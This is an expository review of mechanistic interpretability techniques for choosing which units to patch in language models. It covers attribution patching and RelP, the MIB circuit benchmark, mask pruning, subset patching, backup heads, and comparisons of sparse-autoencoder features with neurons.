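The last version would find both neurons in cases where single patches might miss them. A common way to move all the internal values together is to interpolate between the two inputs and recompute those values at each step. Arora and colleagues point out that recent work using this approach multiplies the average slope by the unit's total change, which is right only if the unit changes at a steady rate. If the slope is 1 for the first nine tenths of the path and 0 for the last tenth, a unit that changes only in the last tenth should score 0, but it gets 0.9 times its change. Conductance, an older variant, avoids this problem by weighting each step's slope by the unit's change in that step.

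RelP, short for relevance patching, keeps the cost of attribution patching and changes the backward pass. Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, use the formula

RelPᵢ = (aᵢ(source) − aᵢ(base)) × ρᵢ

where ρᵢ replaces the slope. To compute it, one treats parts of the network as constants: the number that rescales the residual stream, the attention weights, and the factor Φ(x) in x·Φ(x). The rest is nearly linear. The exception is the gated MLP in many recent models, which multiplies two functions of the same input. Doubling the input of such a product quadruples the output, so slope times input comes to twice the output. RelP halves the gradient there to correct for this.

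In tests of eight models on 100 pairs of IOI prompts, RelP agreed better with real patching than attribution patching did. The largest gains were on MLP outputs and the residual stream. For MLP outputs in GPT-2 Large, the correlation with real patching effects was 0.006 for attribution patching and 0.956 for RelP. These tests scored the outputs of whole blocks, so they don't show how well RelP ranks single neurons, which Arora and colleagues tested separately.

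RelP still uses only values from the base run, so in the GELU example it uses a factor of 0.16 and predicts a change of 0.32, which has the right sign but is a third of the true size. And because it holds attention weights fixed, it leaves out any effect a unit has by changing where a later head attends.

Nanda recommends using attribution scores to make a shortlist and then patching the units on it. Patching reveals which of these units scored too high, but a unit whose score is wrongly near zero is never patched, so missed units are the more serious error. But a linear estimate may flag a network's backup heads even though patching them would show little effect. These heads change their behaviour when another head fails, and the change roughly cancels out over the full patch but not partway through it.

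### Choosing by what a unit encodes

Researchers can also choose units without looking at the model's output. One method is to train a probe, a simple classifier that predicts a property such as grammatical number from the units' values on labelled sentences, and keep the units with the largest weights. A simpler method is to keep the units whose average values differ most between singular and plural sentences. Both methods need only ordinary runs of the model.

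These rules find where information is present, which need not be where the model uses it. A neuron could track grammatical number perfectly even if its output vector has no effect on later layers. In *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, Antverg and Belinkov (2021) compared three ways of ranking neurons for a given property, two that use probes and a simple one that doesn't. They judged each ranking by how well a classifier could read the property from the top neurons, and separately by how much changing those neurons altered the property in the model's output. The two tests gave different results, so the neurons that encode a property are not always the ones the model uses.

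Choosing neurons by their text descriptions adds another source of error. Arora and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 8B Instruct for the capital of the state containing Dallas. They used attribution scores to select 257 neurons, then chose 23 with meaningful descriptions. Another language model had written the descriptions from examples of when each neuron is active. The 23 neurons fell into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Multiplying a group's activations by a constant between −4 and 4 changed the model's top answer for five of the groups, but not for the "state" group, even though its descriptions fitted the task.

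Searching for neurons by label can also miss important ones. In the same model family, the neuron with the highest score at the subject noun in one agreement task had a label about the Portuguese word "podem" on one side and about "direct references to objects or concepts" on the other. A search of the labels for "plural" would have missed this neuron, but the researchers read the examples themselves and found that it responds to plural subjects in English.

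### The circuit track of MIB

*MIB* (2025), the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, compares selection methods on common tasks and models. It has a public test set for development and a private one for its leaderboard. One track is for circuits, and another is for methods that locate a variable inside a model's state. The units in the circuit track are attention heads, MLP blocks and the edges between them. An edge is the part of one component's input that comes from another component's output. The circuit track uses GPT-2 small, Qwen-2.5 0.5B, Gemma-2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. Its tasks are IOI, arithmetic, multiple-choice questions (MCQA), and the science questions of the AI2 Reasoning Challenge (ARC), which has an easy and a hard part.

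A method has to supply circuits of many sizes. Let F(k) be the faithfulness of the circuit that contains a share k of the model's edges, with the remaining edges taking their values from the source input. The benchmark then computes

CPR = ∫ F(k) dk and CMD = ∫ |1 − F(k)| dk, for k from 0 to 1

The circuit performance ratio (CPR) measures how well a circuit performs, so higher is better. The circuit-model distance (CMD) measures how far the circuit's performance is from the full model's, so lower is better. A circuit can score well on CPR and poorly on CMD. On IOI in Gemma-2, the standard method reaches a CPR of 5.6, meaning its circuits perform on average more than five times as well as the full model, because they leave out the edges that work against the correct answer. This is useful for finding helpful edges, but such a circuit is a poor description of what the model does.

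Arora and colleagues ran RelP on the Llama 3.1 part of the benchmark and listed its scores with the published results. The scores below are CMD.

| Method | IOI | ARC, hard part | Average of five tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random selection | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Nodes, attribution patching | 0.29 | 0.69 | 0.45 |
| Nodes, integrated gradients | 0.19 | 0.67 | 0.41 |
| Edges, attribution patching | 0.01 | 0.18 | 0.08 |
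| Edges, attribution patching with mean values | 0.04 | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| Edges, integrated gradients over inputs | 0.01 | 0.22 | 0.10 |
| Edges, integrated gradients over activations | 0.01 | 0.37 | 0.16 |
| Edges, RelP | 0.01 | 0.15 | 0.08 |

The choice between nodes and edges matters far more here than the formula for the score. This makes sense because choosing a whole head includes even the connections the task doesn't need. Among the edge methods, the formulas perform almost equally well on the easier tasks. On this model, RelP ties with plain attribution patching on average, although Arora and colleagues describe it as the best attribution method on the benchmark. *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task* (Nikankin, Arad and colleagues, 2025) reports that integrated gradients over inputs, applied to edges, did best across most of the models and tasks in the original comparison.

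### Changing only how edges are selected

Most work on these methods has tried to improve the scores. Nikankin and colleagues kept the scores from integrated gradients and tried three changes to the step that turns them into a circuit. The standard procedure works backwards from the output, adding the highest-scoring edges that lead into components already in the circuit, and then removes anything disconnected.

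One study used bootstrapping to choose edges. It drew ten resamples of the training data, with replacement, and recomputed every edge's score on each. In GPT-2 on IOI, 9.1% of the edges had a positive score in some resamples and a negative one in others. The study kept an edge only if a confidence interval around its average score lay entirely on one side of a threshold.

For CMD, the standard procedure ranks edges by the absolute value of their scores. This can bring in too many edges that hurt performance, so Nikankin and colleagues first filled a fixed share of the circuit with the edges with the highest positive scores.

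*Integer programming.* This method uses a solver to find the connected circuit with the highest total score for a given number of edges, instead of adding edges one by one.

For each metric, they picked the combination that did best on validation data and measured it on the public test sets. Both combinations used integer programming, with the positive share for CMD and bootstrapping for CPR.

| Task and model | CMD, standard | CMD, new | CPR, standard | CPR, new |
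|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI, GPT-2 | 0.0308 | 0.0294 | 2.49 | 2.51 |
| IOI, Qwen-2.5 | 0.0374 | 0.0370 | 2.27 | 2.51 |
| IOI, Gemma-2 | 0.0658 | 0.0760 | 5.62 | 5.45 |
| MCQA, Qwen-2.5 | 0.1846 | 0.1820 | 1.06 | 1.09 |
| MCQA, Gemma-2 | 0.0880 | 0.0907 | 1.88 | 1.91 |
| ARC, easy part, Gemma-2 | 0.0458 | 0.0451 | 1.91 | 1.89 |

On each metric, the new selection was better in four of six cases and worse in two. The only sizeable gain was about 11%, in CPR for Qwen-2.5 on IOI. The gains looked bigger on the validation data. For GPT-2 on IOI, CPR rose by 0.25 on the validation data but only 0.02 on the test set, and a validation gain of 0.09 on ARC became a small loss on the test set. Choosing among selection methods by their measured performance creates the same bias as choosing among units.

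The bootstrap filter is also less strict than its 95% interval suggests. Nikankin and colleagues divide the spread of the ten resampled scores by √10, but that spread already estimates the standard error of an edge's score, so the interval is about a third as wide as it should be. With a threshold of zero, an edge would pass if its score were more than about 0.6 standard errors from zero, and over half of all edges with no true effect would pass. The interval also narrows with more resamples, even though the data stay the same. On MCQA in Qwen-2.5, the validation CPR fell from 1.39 with five resamples to 1.08 with fifteen, while for GPT-2 on IOI it rose slightly.

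I find the integer programming result the most informative of the three.

The solver found circuits with much higher total scores than the standard procedure did, but the circuits were hardly more faithful. Nikankin and colleagues conclude that the problem is the scores themselves. Even accurate scores for single edges might not be enough, because adding them up ignores all interactions between edges.

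Other entries in the same competition combined several methods. Another paper titled *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task* (2025), on ensembles, used gradient scores as the starting point for edge pruning, which is slower and more precise. It got its best results by combining the edge-pruning output with that of other methods. The organisers' summary, *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), also reports that ensembles and filtering out unstable components were particularly effective.

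### Training a mask

A trained mask evaluates whole sets, so it can take interactions into account. Each unit i gets a number τᵢ. The unit keeps its value if τᵢ is positive and otherwise takes a fixed replacement value. One then adjusts all these numbers by gradient descent to minimise

task loss + λ × (number of units kept)

where a larger λ gives a smaller circuit. An on/off switch has a slope of zero almost everywhere, so the backward pass uses the slope of a smooth curve instead. Each training step costs about one forward and one backward pass on a batch of prompts, however many units there are, but training takes many steps. The result can depend on the starting values and the order of the data.

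*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* applies this to models that OpenAI researchers trained with most weights fixed at zero. In the sparsest, only about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero. For each of 20 simple tasks in Python code, the researchers looked for the smallest circuit with a task loss of at most 0.15, replacing deleted units with their average values over the training data. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary model of similar overall ability. One circuit uses 12 units and 9 connections to close a string with the right kind of quotation mark. Deleting the circuits from the full models severely damaged performance.

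In 2026, a researcher replicated this work on models trained on short stories. Sparse models again usually had smaller circuits, but several tests suggested that the circuits didn't match what the full models were doing.

- The researcher pruned a model for a nonsense task, in which it had to continue a sentence with "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. About 30 units were enough for over 95% accuracy. The ordinary task of choosing "he" or "she" needed about 10.
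- In the full model, one attention head looked mainly at the name. In the pruned circuit the same head attended equally to every word, and the circuit worked only because the remaining units were nearly silent except on names.
- One unit was active on male names in the full model and on female names, with the opposite sign, in the pruned one.

The clearest test used sentences with two names, where the model had to choose "him" or "her" to match the first name. The training prompts always paired a man with a woman, so a circuit could succeed by choosing the opposite of the second person's gender. That shortcut fails when both people have the same gender, but the full model was right on 81% of such prompts, so it can't have been relying on the shortcut. Of 100 pruning runs, 77 reached the target loss, and many of those produced circuits that used only the shortcut.

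A small example shows how pruning can produce such circuits. Suppose three units carry the same information and contribute +1, +1 and −1 to the correct answer, so the full model scores 1. A circuit made of just one positive unit also scores 1, and removing that unit from the model leaves a score of 0. The circuit therefore has perfect faithfulness and completeness, and passes the stricter IOI test on every subset, although it leaves out two of the three units involved. If the contributions were just +1 and −1, the full model couldn't do the task, but deleting the negative unit would make it look as if it could. Many such deletions are possible in a large network, and the penalty on size favours whichever one reaches the target with the fewest units left.

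Rescaling makes this easier because a pruned model adds less to the residual stream. The final rescaling step then magnifies what remains, so a few weak contributions can determine the answer. When the researcher fixed the rescaling at the full model's values, the circuits became much larger. They generalised better to same-gender prompts in one model but worse in a smaller one, so fixing the rescaling doesn't fully solve the problem.

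These results may not apply directly to the original circuits, because the replication replaced deleted units with zero, while the original work used averages. The researcher chose zeros because they gave smaller circuits, but acknowledges that circuits found with averages might have been more faithful, though this would have taken around 100 units for a simple pronoun task. The criticism also concerns the pruning method and leaves open whether training sparse models is worthwhile.

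The OpenAI researchers had evidence beyond low loss for one of their circuits, which determines whether to close a list with one bracket or two by averaging a signal from the opening brackets over the whole context. If the unpruned model works this way, a longer list should weaken the signal and cause mistakes. The model did make mistakes when they tested it on longer lists. This prediction would probably have been wrong if the circuit's low loss were only an artifact of the deletions, so the result is good evidence for the bracket circuit, though not for the others.

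A more general safeguard is to delete subsets of the units outside the circuit rather than all of them at once. With random subsets, the single positive unit in the three-unit example no longer looks perfect, because the score is 2 if only the negative unit is deleted and 0 if only the other positive unit is deleted. One could also search adversarially for subsets that break the circuit. The search would have to use the same subset for a whole batch of prompts, since otherwise it could break even a faithful circuit by exploiting noise in individual prompts.

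## Experiments that patch many subsets of the same units

A ranking gives one set of each size, and the result of patching that set doesn't show whether a smaller set, or a completely different one, would have worked as well. To find out, researchers can fix a pool of units and patch different subsets of it. They can try every subset if the pool is small, but have to sample or search if it is larger.

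### All 4,096 subsets of twelve neurons

For each question, Yavuz used one prompt to choose a pool of twelve neurons, then kept the pool fixed and measured the effect of patching every subset of it. Yavuz chose half of each pool using gradient estimates rather than measured effects, so a pool could include neurons that have little effect when patched alone.

The first experiment set neurons to zero in Qwen3-0.6B while the model answered ten multiple-choice questions about capital cities. The effects were almost perfectly additive. The sum of the single-neuron effects predicted a subset's joint effect with an R² of 0.99 and a slope of 1.00, and no pair of neurons interacted beyond the threshold. Setting the group to zero also cut the model's margin by 24% on ten new questions, compared with 27% on the original ones. But these neurons' values hardly vary between questions, so a group can pass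 all these tests without carrying any information about a particular city.

The second experiment used questions that combine two facts. To answer "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?", a model has to link the film to Simba and Simba to Scar. Yavuz wrote 20 such questions and kept those where the model could recall both facts and gave the right final answer by at least 1 logit. The source prompt covered only the first fact, such as the name of the film's main character. A patch "flipped" the answer if it made Simba a more likely answer than Scar.

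| | Qwen3-1.7B | Llama-3.2-1B | Gemma-3-1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions tested | 11 | 11 | 10 |
| Flipped by all 12 neurons | 10 | 10 | 8 |
| Flipped by 12 random neurons | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Smallest flipping subset, median (range) | 4 (1–6) | 2 (1–8) | 2 (1–7) |
| Questions with two disjoint flipping subsets | 3 | 7 | 7 |
| R² of the additive fit | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.84 |
| Slope of the additive fit | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.83 |
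| Pairs with a clear interaction | 4 of 726 | 7 of 726 | 11 of 660 |

Changing the model's answer rarely required all twelve patches. On the Lion King question, the smallest subset that changed the answer had four neurons in Qwen, eight in Llama and seven in Gemma. The effect grew smoothly with the number of patched neurons.

In the last two rows of the table, hardly any pairs counted as interacting, yet the slopes show that patching a subset typically had about a fifth less effect than the sum of its neurons' individual effects. Many small interactions can produce this shortfall. Twelve neurons form 66 pairs, so a 20% shortfall for the whole group requires an average of only 0.3% of the summed effect from each pair. Yavuz counted an interaction only if it exceeded 5% of the whole group's effect and three times the measurement noise, so a low count of interacting pairs is weak evidence that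 effects are additive.

### What disjoint subsets show

In 17 of the 28 flipped cases, two subsets with no neuron in common could each flip the answer. This can happen without the model storing the same information twice, if the neurons' effects add up. Suppose the model prefers Scar by 3 logits and a group of neurons shifts the margin by 8. The group can contain two separate halves that each shift it by 4, so either half can flip the answer even though no neuron is a backup for any other.

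If effects add, disjoint subsets can each flip the answer only when the neurons' favourable effects total more than twice the margin. The median effect of a whole group was between 1.5 and 1.9 times the margin, so many questions were close to that threshold. This would also explain why disjoint subsets were more common when the model was less confident. They existed in 13 of 15 cases with a margin below 4 logits and in 4 of 13 cases with a larger margin. Yavuz chose the cut-off of 4 after seeing some of the results and presents this comparison as exploratory.

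The number of alternative sets has the same ambiguity, since a large number may simply mean that the effect is spread evenly. Yavuz calls a subset minimal if it passes some threshold and none of its own subsets does. In the capital-city experiment, each question had between 15 and 306 minimal sets that produced half of the group's effect, although no pair of neurons interacted. Twelve neurons with equal, independent effects would have 924 such sets, because any six of them would produce half of the effect.

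### Transfer, and what the pool leaves out

To test whether the results depended on wording, Yavuz applied the same subsets to rephrased questions. Subsets that had large effects on the original question also had large effects on the rephrased one, with rank correlations of 0.97 to 0.98. This is good evidence that the same neurons matter, but weaker evidence about the size of their effects, because a rank correlation would stay the same if every effect halved. Part of the correlation also arises because larger subsets tend to have larger effects.

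On other two-step questions, patching the same neurons shifted the margin by only 9% to 18%, so the groups are tied to their own question. But they don't work purely by supplying the intermediate answer. When Yavuz patched each group, including the Lion King group, with values from an unrelated two-step question, the median margin still fell by 85% to 92%. Much of the effect therefore comes from disrupting "Scar", whatever replaces the original values. Patching from the matching question does have a further effect, since it raised the logit of the intermediate answer by a median of 4.1 while lowering that of the final answer by 3.7.

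These results apply only to the twelve neurons in the pool. In nine of the more confident cases, any two flipping subsets shared at least one neuron, but a flipping subset might exist entirely outside the pool, so this doesn't show that any neuron is indispensable to the model. The selection rule also favours neurons with large individual effects. Two neurons that matter only in combination could both rank too low to enter the pool, and even an exhaustive test of the pool would then miss them. Yavuz also didn't patch any position before the last token of the prompt, and the model may do much of the work of retrieving the first fact at those earlier positions.

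### Removing sets of attention heads

The 26-head IOI circuit has too many subsets to test them all, so Wang and colleagues removed ten random subsets, each functional class of heads, and subsets they built greedily. Only removing the greedy subsets made the circuit and the full model perform very differently.

At each step, the greedy search drew ten candidate heads at random and added the one with the largest effect. The sets it found mixed heads from different functional classes. One contained two heads that copy the correct name to the output, two that help detect the repeated name, and one that passes information from each token to the next. Removing heads class by class would never test this combination, and ten random draws would be very unlikely to include it.

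A single subset with a large discrepancy is enough to refute the claim that the circuit matches the model under every removal, but it doesn't show how the circuit compares with other circuits. The greedy search, which looks for the worst case, found similarly large discrepancies in the smaller, naive circuit, even though that circuit had done much worse under random removals.

Removing heads from the circuit also shows that a head's effect depends on what else is missing. Three "name mover" heads write the correct name into the output, and in the intact model all three raise the logit difference. But with two of them already removed from the circuit, removing the third increased the logit difference from 1.91 to 2.11. Wang and colleagues required each head to change the circuit's score by a noticeable amount after some other set had been removed. They ignored the sign of the change, so this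 head passed even though removing it in that context improved the score.

### Backup heads and self-repair

When Wang and colleagues removed all three name movers at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads compensated. Eight of these, which the paper calls backup name movers, had contributed little to the output before the removal but were among its main contributors afterwards. Two other heads normally push against the correct answer. After the removal, one pushed against it less and the other began to push towards it.

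Removing the backup heads as well reveals the compensation. With the three name movers gone, the circuit had a logit difference of 2.11. Removing six of the backup heads, one after another, lowered it to 0.81. A researcher who removed only the name movers might have concluded that they were almost irrelevant, although they normally write the answer.

Wang and colleagues suspected that dropout was responsible. Dropout switches off random parts of a network during training, which would favour networks with spare components. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found the same behaviour in a 7-billion-parameter language model trained without dropout, so dropout can't be the whole explanation.

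One study compared two measures of a layer's importance on 1,209 prompts about facts. The direct effect is what the layer itself adds to the logit of the model's preferred answer. The total effect is the change in that logit when the layer's output is replaced with its output on other prompts and all later layers are allowed to respond. If the later layers didn't respond, the two effects would be about the same size. When the replaced layer was in the middle of the network, later layers made up for roughly 70% of the loss. Patching a layer that directly adds 1 to the answer's logit would then lower that logit by only about 0.3.

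This 70% combines two mechanisms. In one, a later attention layer contributes more after an earlier one is disabled, much as the backup heads do. In the other, late MLP layers that normally suppress the leading answer suppress it less when it is weaker. Because these MLP layers never supply the answer themselves, they aren't substitutes for the missing attention layer, and the 70% overstates how much of the network is redundant. The MLP layers' share of the compensation grew with depth, reaching nearly all of it by layer 23 of 32.

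Backups have little effect until the main components are removed, so choosing a set by ranking single effects will place the backups near the bottom. The ranking may also place the main components too low, because the backups compensate for their removal. McGrath and colleagues point out that this compensation is usually incomplete, so an automated search still has some signal to use.

Backups would make a joint effect larger than the sum of the individual effects. Yavuz's subsets usually had a smaller effect than that sum, so there was no general sign of backups within the pools. But a pool of neurons with large individual effects is unlikely to contain them.

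### Patching neighbouring layers together

Later layers also counteract earlier ones when nobody intervenes. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) measured the angle between what each layer adds to the residual stream and what the next layer adds. In five of seven model families, the two additions partly opposed each other, with an average cosine of about −0.2, where 0 means unrelated and −1 means exactly opposite. The opposition was strongest in the first two-thirds of the layers.

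To check that the next layer was really responding, Patrawala and colleagues scaled a layer's output from zero to twice its normal size. The next layer's opposition rose and fell roughly in proportion. The next layer cancelled changes almost completely along some directions but amplified them along others.

A layer may look unimportant when patched alone but important when patched together with the next layer. This can happen when the patch changes the first layer's output along a direction that the next layer cancels, so little of the change reaches the rest of the network. Patching both layers from the source run avoids this because it copies both what the first layer added in that run and how the next layer corrected it.

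In the best-known experiment that patches a window of layers, Meng and colleagues (2022) studied factual recall in GPT-2 XL by restoring the outputs of ten neighbouring MLP layers at a time (*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*). The effect peaked in the middle layers, at the last token of the subject's name, and they concluded that these layers retrieve the fact. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, compared patching windows with patching each layer separately and adding up the effects. Patching windows gave a more pronounced peak, so part of the apparent localisation came from patching the layers together.

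Patching a window of layers also makes the effect harder to locate. If a single layer produced the whole effect, all ten windows containing it would show the effect. If ten layers each contributed a little, the window covering all of them would show the strongest effect, and a plot of the results could again have one broad peak. Patching single layers can help distinguish these cases, but it will underestimate the effect of layers that matter only in combination. Opposition between neighbouring layers probably doesn't explain the result in GPT-2 XL, because Patrawala and colleagues didn't find that pattern in GPT-2.

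### Random subsets as a check on a ranking

Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, has 2.7 billion neurons on a 1,024-token prompt if one counts each position separately. Patching only the neurons ranked highest by gradient estimates leaves out any whose estimate was wrongly low. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, patch random subsets of units to put an upper limit on the effect of any unit that the ranking missed.

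1. Rank all units by their gradient estimates and set aside the top ones, for example the top 1,024.
2. Draw a prompt pair and a random subset of the remaining units, including each with a small probability p, such as 1%. Patch the whole subset and record the effect. Repeat this many times.
3. For each unit, take the average effect of the subsets that contained it and subtract the average effect of those that didn't.
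4. Find the smallest threshold for which a statistical test can reject, for every remaining unit, the possibility that its true effect is at least that large.

The method is efficient because each run provides information about every unit. With 131,072 units and p = 1%, one run patches about 1,300 of them. That run mixes their effects together, but over many runs each of the other units is patched at about the same rate whether or not a given unit is patched, so their contributions tend to cancel.

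Unlike in a search for the largest effect, random error here makes the limit too cautious. In the earlier example, 10,000 units had no true effect and each measurement had a standard error of 0.02, so the largest measured effect, positive or negative, would be about 0.08. A 99% limit has to be another 2.3 standard errors higher, at about 0.13. More runs bring the limit down. It needs no further correction for the number of units, because it holds only if every unit passes the test.

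Kramár and colleagues also derive how interactions affect the estimate. If units interact only in pairs, the expected result for a unit is

its own effect + p × (the sum of its interactions with all other units)

If a unit does nothing alone but has an effect of 0.6 together with one partner, the method with p = 1% would estimate its effect at 0.006. The limit therefore covers units with a substantial effect of their own, and it can be very low even if the ranking missed an important pair. A backup head with no effect when patched alone wouldn't count as a miss either. Raising p would give interactions more weight, but in early trials values above 3% consistently made the method worse at finding the most important units.

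The test also assumes that the measured effects are roughly normally distributed. Kramár and colleagues inspected the effects and found this to be mostly true. Within these limits, the test can show how much an untested unit might matter, which patching only the top-ranked units cannot.

### How many inputs determine a neuron's activation

One can also study subsets without using the model's answer. Knittel and Pfister (2026), in *Sparse Inter-Layer Dependencies of Transformer FFN Neurons*, tested how many earlier units are enough to reproduce a single neuron's activation. They ran the test on every MLP neuron in Qwen2.5-0.5B and in four sizes of GPT-2.

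Before the nonlinearity, a neuron's value is a weighted sum of everything that earlier neurons and attention blocks have written to the residual stream, divided by a rescaling factor. Knittel and Pfister scored each input by how much its term in this sum varies across ordinary text:

score = (weight from the input to the neuron)² × variance of the input's rescaled activation

They kept the K inputs with the highest scores, along with the token's own embedding, and replaced each of the other inputs with its average. They left the rescaling factor at its true value.

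Ranking is more reliable here than in most patching experiments because the terms of a sum can't interact. It can still be misleading when terms are correlated. For example, two terms that always cancel would both get high scores, even though replacing both with their averages would change nothing.

With 5% of the inputs, the reconstructed values separated active from inactive neurons with an AUROC above 0.9 in most layers. This means a randomly chosen active case had a higher reconstructed value than a randomly chosen inactive one more than 90% of the time. Random inputs did much worse, and a random 25% gave an AUROC of only about 0.70 to 0.86 in the middle layer of each model.

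A neuron in the last layer of GPT-2 small can receive input from about 43,000 earlier neurons and attention coordinates, so 5% of its inputs is still more than 2,000. Far fewer matter for any one token, because most neurons are nearly inactive most of the time. The results hardly changed when Knittel and Pfister also replaced all but the most active 5% of upstream neurons in each layer with an average inactive value.

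They then applied the selection to all neurons in all layers at once, so that errors could build up through the network. Dropping the lowest-scoring 25% of each neuron's inputs barely affected the model's ability to predict text, while dropping a random 25% noticeably worsened it. With much smaller sets, the errors grew quickly. Choosing inputs separately for each neuron stopped being better than using a single list for the whole network once the sets shrank to somewhere between 5% and 10% of the inputs in the two smaller GPT-2 models, about 15% in the two larger ones, and between 15% and 25% in Qwen. A set that is large enough for one neuron on its own can therefore be too small when every neuron depends on a reduced set.

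The experiment shows that the selected inputs are sufficient when the others take their average values, but not that they are necessary. Knittel and Pfister compared random sets with sets of different sizes taken from a few rankings, but didn't look for a different 5% that would work equally well.

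## Comparisons of neurons with learned features

The subset experiments described so far each used one kind of unit and varied which units to patch, but the kind of unit also matters. A change that requires patching one unit in one description of a model's state can require patching thousands in another, and patching a few of those thousands can alter properties the experimenter meant to leave unchanged.

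### One patch in two sets of coordinates

Suppose a state has two neurons, and the model stores two features in it along the directions (1, 1)/√2 and (1, −1)/√2. The features have strengths 0 and 1 in the base run and 1 and 1 in the source run, so the runs differ only in the first feature. But both neurons differ, with values (0.71, −0.71) in the base run and (1.41, 0) in the source run.

| Units patched | Strength of first feature | Strength of second feature |
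|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 |
| First neuron | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Second neuron | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Both neurons | 1 | 1 |
| First feature | 1 | 1 |

Patching the first neuron moves the first feature only halfway and raises the second feature to 1.5, a strength it has in neither run. Patching the second neuron also moves the first feature halfway, but lowers the second feature to 0.5. Patching both neurons cancels these side effects. Patching the first feature alone gives the intended result without changing the second.

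The choice of unit can also create interactions. If a later layer responds only when the first feature exceeds 0.75, patching either neuron alone has no effect, but patching both has the full effect. This looks like the AND case, even though the model isn't combining two separate signals, and a ranking of single neurons would miss both neurons.

The example also works in reverse. Suppose later layers read the two neurons separately, and the source run differs from the base run only in the first neuron, which goes from 0 to 1 while the second stays at 1. Patching the direction (1, 1)/√2 then moves the first neuron to 0.5 and the second to 1.5. The better unit is therefore the one that matches what later layers read, which has to be determined by experiment.

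### What a sparse autoencoder adds

The two features above are perpendicular, and there are as many of them as neurons. Sparse autoencoder (SAE) features have neither property. Marks and colleagues trained dictionaries with 64 times as many directions as the state has coordinates, and that many directions can't all be perpendicular. If two directions have a cosine of 0.3, raising the first feature by 1 also moves the state by 0.3 along the second. A later component that reads the second direction will respond, although the second feature isn't in S.

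The size of S also becomes ambiguous when there are more directions than coordinates. For example, three directions in a plane at 120° to each other sum to zero, so raising the first by 1 changes the state exactly as lowering each of the other two by 1 does. The same patch can therefore be described with either one or two units in S. The SAE's encoder determines which description applies, and running it again on the patched state may not return the weights the experimenter meant to set.

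Every experiment with learned features has to handle the error term, the part of the state that the dictionary fails to reconstruct. For example, if effects add up and patching the whole state moves the output by 6, the features might account for 4.5 and the error term for 1.5.

- In a patch, the experimenter can keep the error at its base value. No set of features can then move the output by more than 4.5, or 75% of the whole-state effect.
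- In an ablation test, the experimenter can freeze the error at its true value on each input and replace only the features outside the circuit. The error then passes information about the input to later layers without counting towards the circuit's size. A circuit with no features at all would keep 25% of the effect, unless the baseline for the score keeps the same errors.
- The error can compete for a place in S like any feature. It then counts as one unit, although in Gemma-2-2B it is a vector of 2,304 numbers.

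The experimenter also chooses the dictionary. A wider dictionary tends to split a feature into narrower ones, so a "plural noun" feature might become separate features for people, objects and groups. S then needs more members to make the same change, even though the model hasn't changed. In absorption, a specific feature activates in place of a general one on some inputs. If a feature for the word "parents" includes plurality in its direction, the general plural feature may not activate on "The parents". Patching the plural feature would then work on "The keys" but have no effect on "The parents", so an S chosen on one group of nouns could fail on another.

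Paulo and Belrose found that "sparse autoencoders trained on the same data learn different features", which is the title of their paper as cited in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026). A set of selected features therefore depends on the dictionary as well as the model. To make a claim about the model alone, a researcher would have to repeat the selection with a second dictionary and check that the new set has a similar effect. Neurons don't have this problem because the model's weights fix them.

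### The result that favoured features

Researchers accepted these complications because neurons seemed hard to interpret. Anthropic (2023) argued that the neuron is not a natural unit for human understanding, since many neurons respond to mixtures of seemingly unrelated inputs. The standard example is a neuron in an image model that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, added that an interpretable feature typically combines extremely many neurons, so tracing it through individual neurons would give an unmanageably large circuit.

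Marks and colleagues provided quantitative evidence for this view in agreement experiments on Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B, using four kinds of sentence. They scored every SAE feature and error term with integrated gradients, kept those above a threshold, and mean-ablated the rest. They then repeated the procedure with neurons in place of features and measured both kinds of circuit on held-out pairs.

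| | Pythia-70M | Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|
| Feature and error units that keep most of the performance | about 100 | about 500 |
| Neurons that keep half of the performance | about 1,500 | about 50,000 |
| Feature units to ablate to remove the performance | a few | a few |
| Neurons to ablate to remove the performance | hundreds | thousands |

The comparison in the top row favors features because it includes error terms. Marks and colleagues acknowledge that comparing an error term with a neuron isn't fair, so they also tested circuits without error terms. Removing the residual stream's error terms severely disrupted the models and lowered the best score any circuit could reach. Removing those of the attention and MLP blocks did less damage. The third row is stronger evidence for features. Ablating a few features removed the models' ability to choose the right verb even when all the error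 terms stayed in place, so the error terms didn't carry enough information to do the task without those features.

Crowdworkers also found features significantly more interpretable than neurons when rating randomly chosen units from Pythia-70M and units from the circuits. The small circuits that Marks and colleagues examined by hand could be understood as a procedure. In sentences like "The girl that the teacher sees", some features detect the number of the subject, others detect where the clause about the teacher begins and ends, and others promote the matching verb form at the end. However, these circuits had 86 units in Pythia and 223 in Gemma, and each kept only 21% of the model's performance.

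### A better neuron baseline

The "neurons" in that comparison were coordinates of the residual stream and of the attention and MLP blocks' outputs, and the axes of these spaces are largely arbitrary. Arora and colleagues repeated the comparison with MLP activations, their term for the values just after the nonlinearity inside the MLP block, which are neurons in the narrow sense.

They used Llama 3.1 8B and the same four agreement tasks:

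| Task | Base input | Correct verb | Change in the source input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | "The parents" | "are" | "parent" |
| Within a relative clause | "The athlete that the managers" | "like" | "manager" |
| Across a relative clause | "The athlete that the managers like" | "does" | "athletes" |
| Across a prepositional phrase | "The secretaries near the cars" | "have" | "secretary" |

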